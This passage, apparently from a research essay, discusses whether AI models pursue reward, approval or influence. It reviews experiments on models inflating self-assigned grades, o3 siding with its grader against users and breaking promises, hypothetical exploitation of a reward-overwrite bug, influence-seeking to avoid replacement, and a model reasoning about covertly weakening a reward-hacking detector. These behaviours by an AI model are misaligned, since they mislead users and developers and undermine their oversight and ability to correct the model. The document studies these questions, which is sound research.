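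If the top grade always gives a reward of 1 and honest grades give at most 0.2, grading honestly yields at least 0.8 less reward per round than cheating. Later honest rounds can't make up the difference, because the top grade will be available in every future round too.

When their own grades set the reward, the models learned to give themselves high grades. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to nearly 1 while its measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. The average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92. The excess was still about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward, so more than half of it may have been ordinary overconfidence. The quality measure also makes the excess look large, because it counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary may share few.

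The models sometimes kept doing the task. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. Grades for film reviews were only about 0.20 too high.

The models in this study were closer than o3 to a rat with an electrode in its brain, since the grade they wrote was itself the reward. But they were trained with REINFORCE, which strengthens whatever earned reward. The models were overconfident from the start, so they often wrote high grades by chance, and training made high grades more common. The models need no idea of reward for this to happen, just as a rat can learn to press a lever without thinking of the current it delivers. A better test of motive would train a model this way, then tell it that some other part of its answer now sets the reward, and see whether it switches at once.

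In other settings too, a high reward doesn't show what a model is pursuing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models trained in simple grid worlds on a reward they could observe. Training raised that reward but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made it worse. This pattern could come from a model that wanted reward or from one that had merely learned a habit that raised it.

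### A reset button that spoils learning

Agents can appear to be wireheading while failing to maximise their reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small game-playing agents, not language models, to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received a reward of up to 1 for finishing. They also had three artificial needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. These needs grew over time, and relieving them also brought reward. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

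The reward from needs has a ceiling. If D is the total strength of the needs, each step pays the amount by which D falls, so over a whole episode the payments add up to:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

D₀ is 0.75, and Dₙ cannot be negative, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs however often it resets them. An agent that resets them once or twice and still finishes can earn at least 1.46 in total. An agent pursuing as much reward as possible would therefore use the reset and finish the game.

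Agents learned to finish the game in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. The agents with the reset earned about 0.7, close to the ceiling on needs but less than half of what they could have earned. Their choices were nearly random, and at the slower rate of need growth they used the reset less often than a random player would. They had failed to learn the game rather than come to prefer the reset. This may be partly because an agent whose needs are already at zero gets little extra reward for picking up a key.

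A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3. The agents were much simpler than language models, so we can infer little about larger systems from these values. But the experiment is a reason to be careful about judging motives from results. An agent seeking reward would have finished the game far more often than these agents did, though a human observer might have called them addicts.

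### A grader's approval and the reward signal

The best evidence of a motive therefore comes from the experiments that changed models' beliefs, in which the models followed the grader's preference. A grader's judgement comes before the reward, much as praise comes before the dopamine it triggers. A cook who works for diners' praise may learn from that dopamine, but we would not say that the cook wants dopamine. By the same standard, we would not say that a model wants its reward signal just because it sides with its grader against its users.

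In Højmark and colleagues' documents, the reward always matched the grader's opinion, so a model that pursued either would have behaved the same way in all of these experiments. New documents could separate the two by describing a fault in OpenAI's software that gave high rewards to programs the grader disliked. A model that pursued approval would still write programs the grader liked, while one that pursued reward would exploit the fault.

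Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an extreme version of the choice, in which a model finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used in training, even though its program fails the tests and the logged score is low. The model would use the bug if it pursued exactly that reward, but would have no reason to if it pursued a good logged score.

Whether a model wants its grader's approval or the reward number that follows matters less for safety than for the comparison with people. A model that breaks a promise in order to please its grader is already disobeying its developers, whether or not it cares about the reward. But people commonly seek approval too, and those who want praise still count as wanting something in the world. If we don't call them reward-seekers for that reason, we must treat o3 the same way.

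People who like praise usually want other things too, and their friends, families and interests limit what they will do for it. By contrast, the late o3 checkpoint had no safety training, and in the promise experiment its behaviour depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. That resembles a strong desire for approval more than the weak desire most people have for pleasure, though programming tasks may bring it out more than ordinary conversation would.

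### Goals close to reward

Redwood Research calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it wants influence over how the system behaves after training, or something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as reward. Other goals of this kind fit the evidence about as well as reward does.

An AI might want reward for the whole task, or might want each single action to do well by the measure that training applies to it. That measure is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones usually counting for less:

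G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Most training of language models gives one reward at the end of a task and credits it to every action. An AI that cared only about the reward for its current action would therefore behave the same as one that cared about the reward for the whole task. Their behaviour would differ if developers scored some actions individually. An AI that cared only about its current action might be less dangerous, because it could hardly seize control of anything in one step.

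An AI might also be motivated to remain in use. Such an influence-seeking AI would give up reward if earning it would lead developers to replace the AI. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to distinguish this motive from reward-seeking. Developers would put an AI on an isolated computer, give it real control over its own training there, and truthfully tell it so. An AI that cared only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it expected to be replaced afterwards. An influence-seeker would behave well so that it remained in use. The test works only if the AI believes it has this control, and it may reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

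Developers could also make matters worse by training against the behaviour the test reveals. This might remove the open reward-seekers and leave influence-seekers, or AIs that had learned to distrust such offers.

Even an AI that wants reward may want it for more than its current task. Much of the text models are trained on refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, so a model might come to care about the rewards of every copy. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to write instructions for a detector of reward hacking. It reasoned about how to weaken the detector without being obvious, although the detector would not affect its score on that task. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to reward-hack.

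The o3 experiments can't distinguish most of these motives. An AI would follow the grader whether it wanted approval for its own sake or wanted to survive training so it could pursue a hidden goal. A collection of narrow habits is a less natural explanation, since the checkpoints responded to preferences they had only just learned, but the variation between kinds of task suggests that habits play some part. The AI might also sincerely want to help but have come to think that users want whatever earns reward. Højmark and colleagues' method counts against this explanation wherever the model remembered both preferences, because the documents stated plainly that users wanted the opposite.
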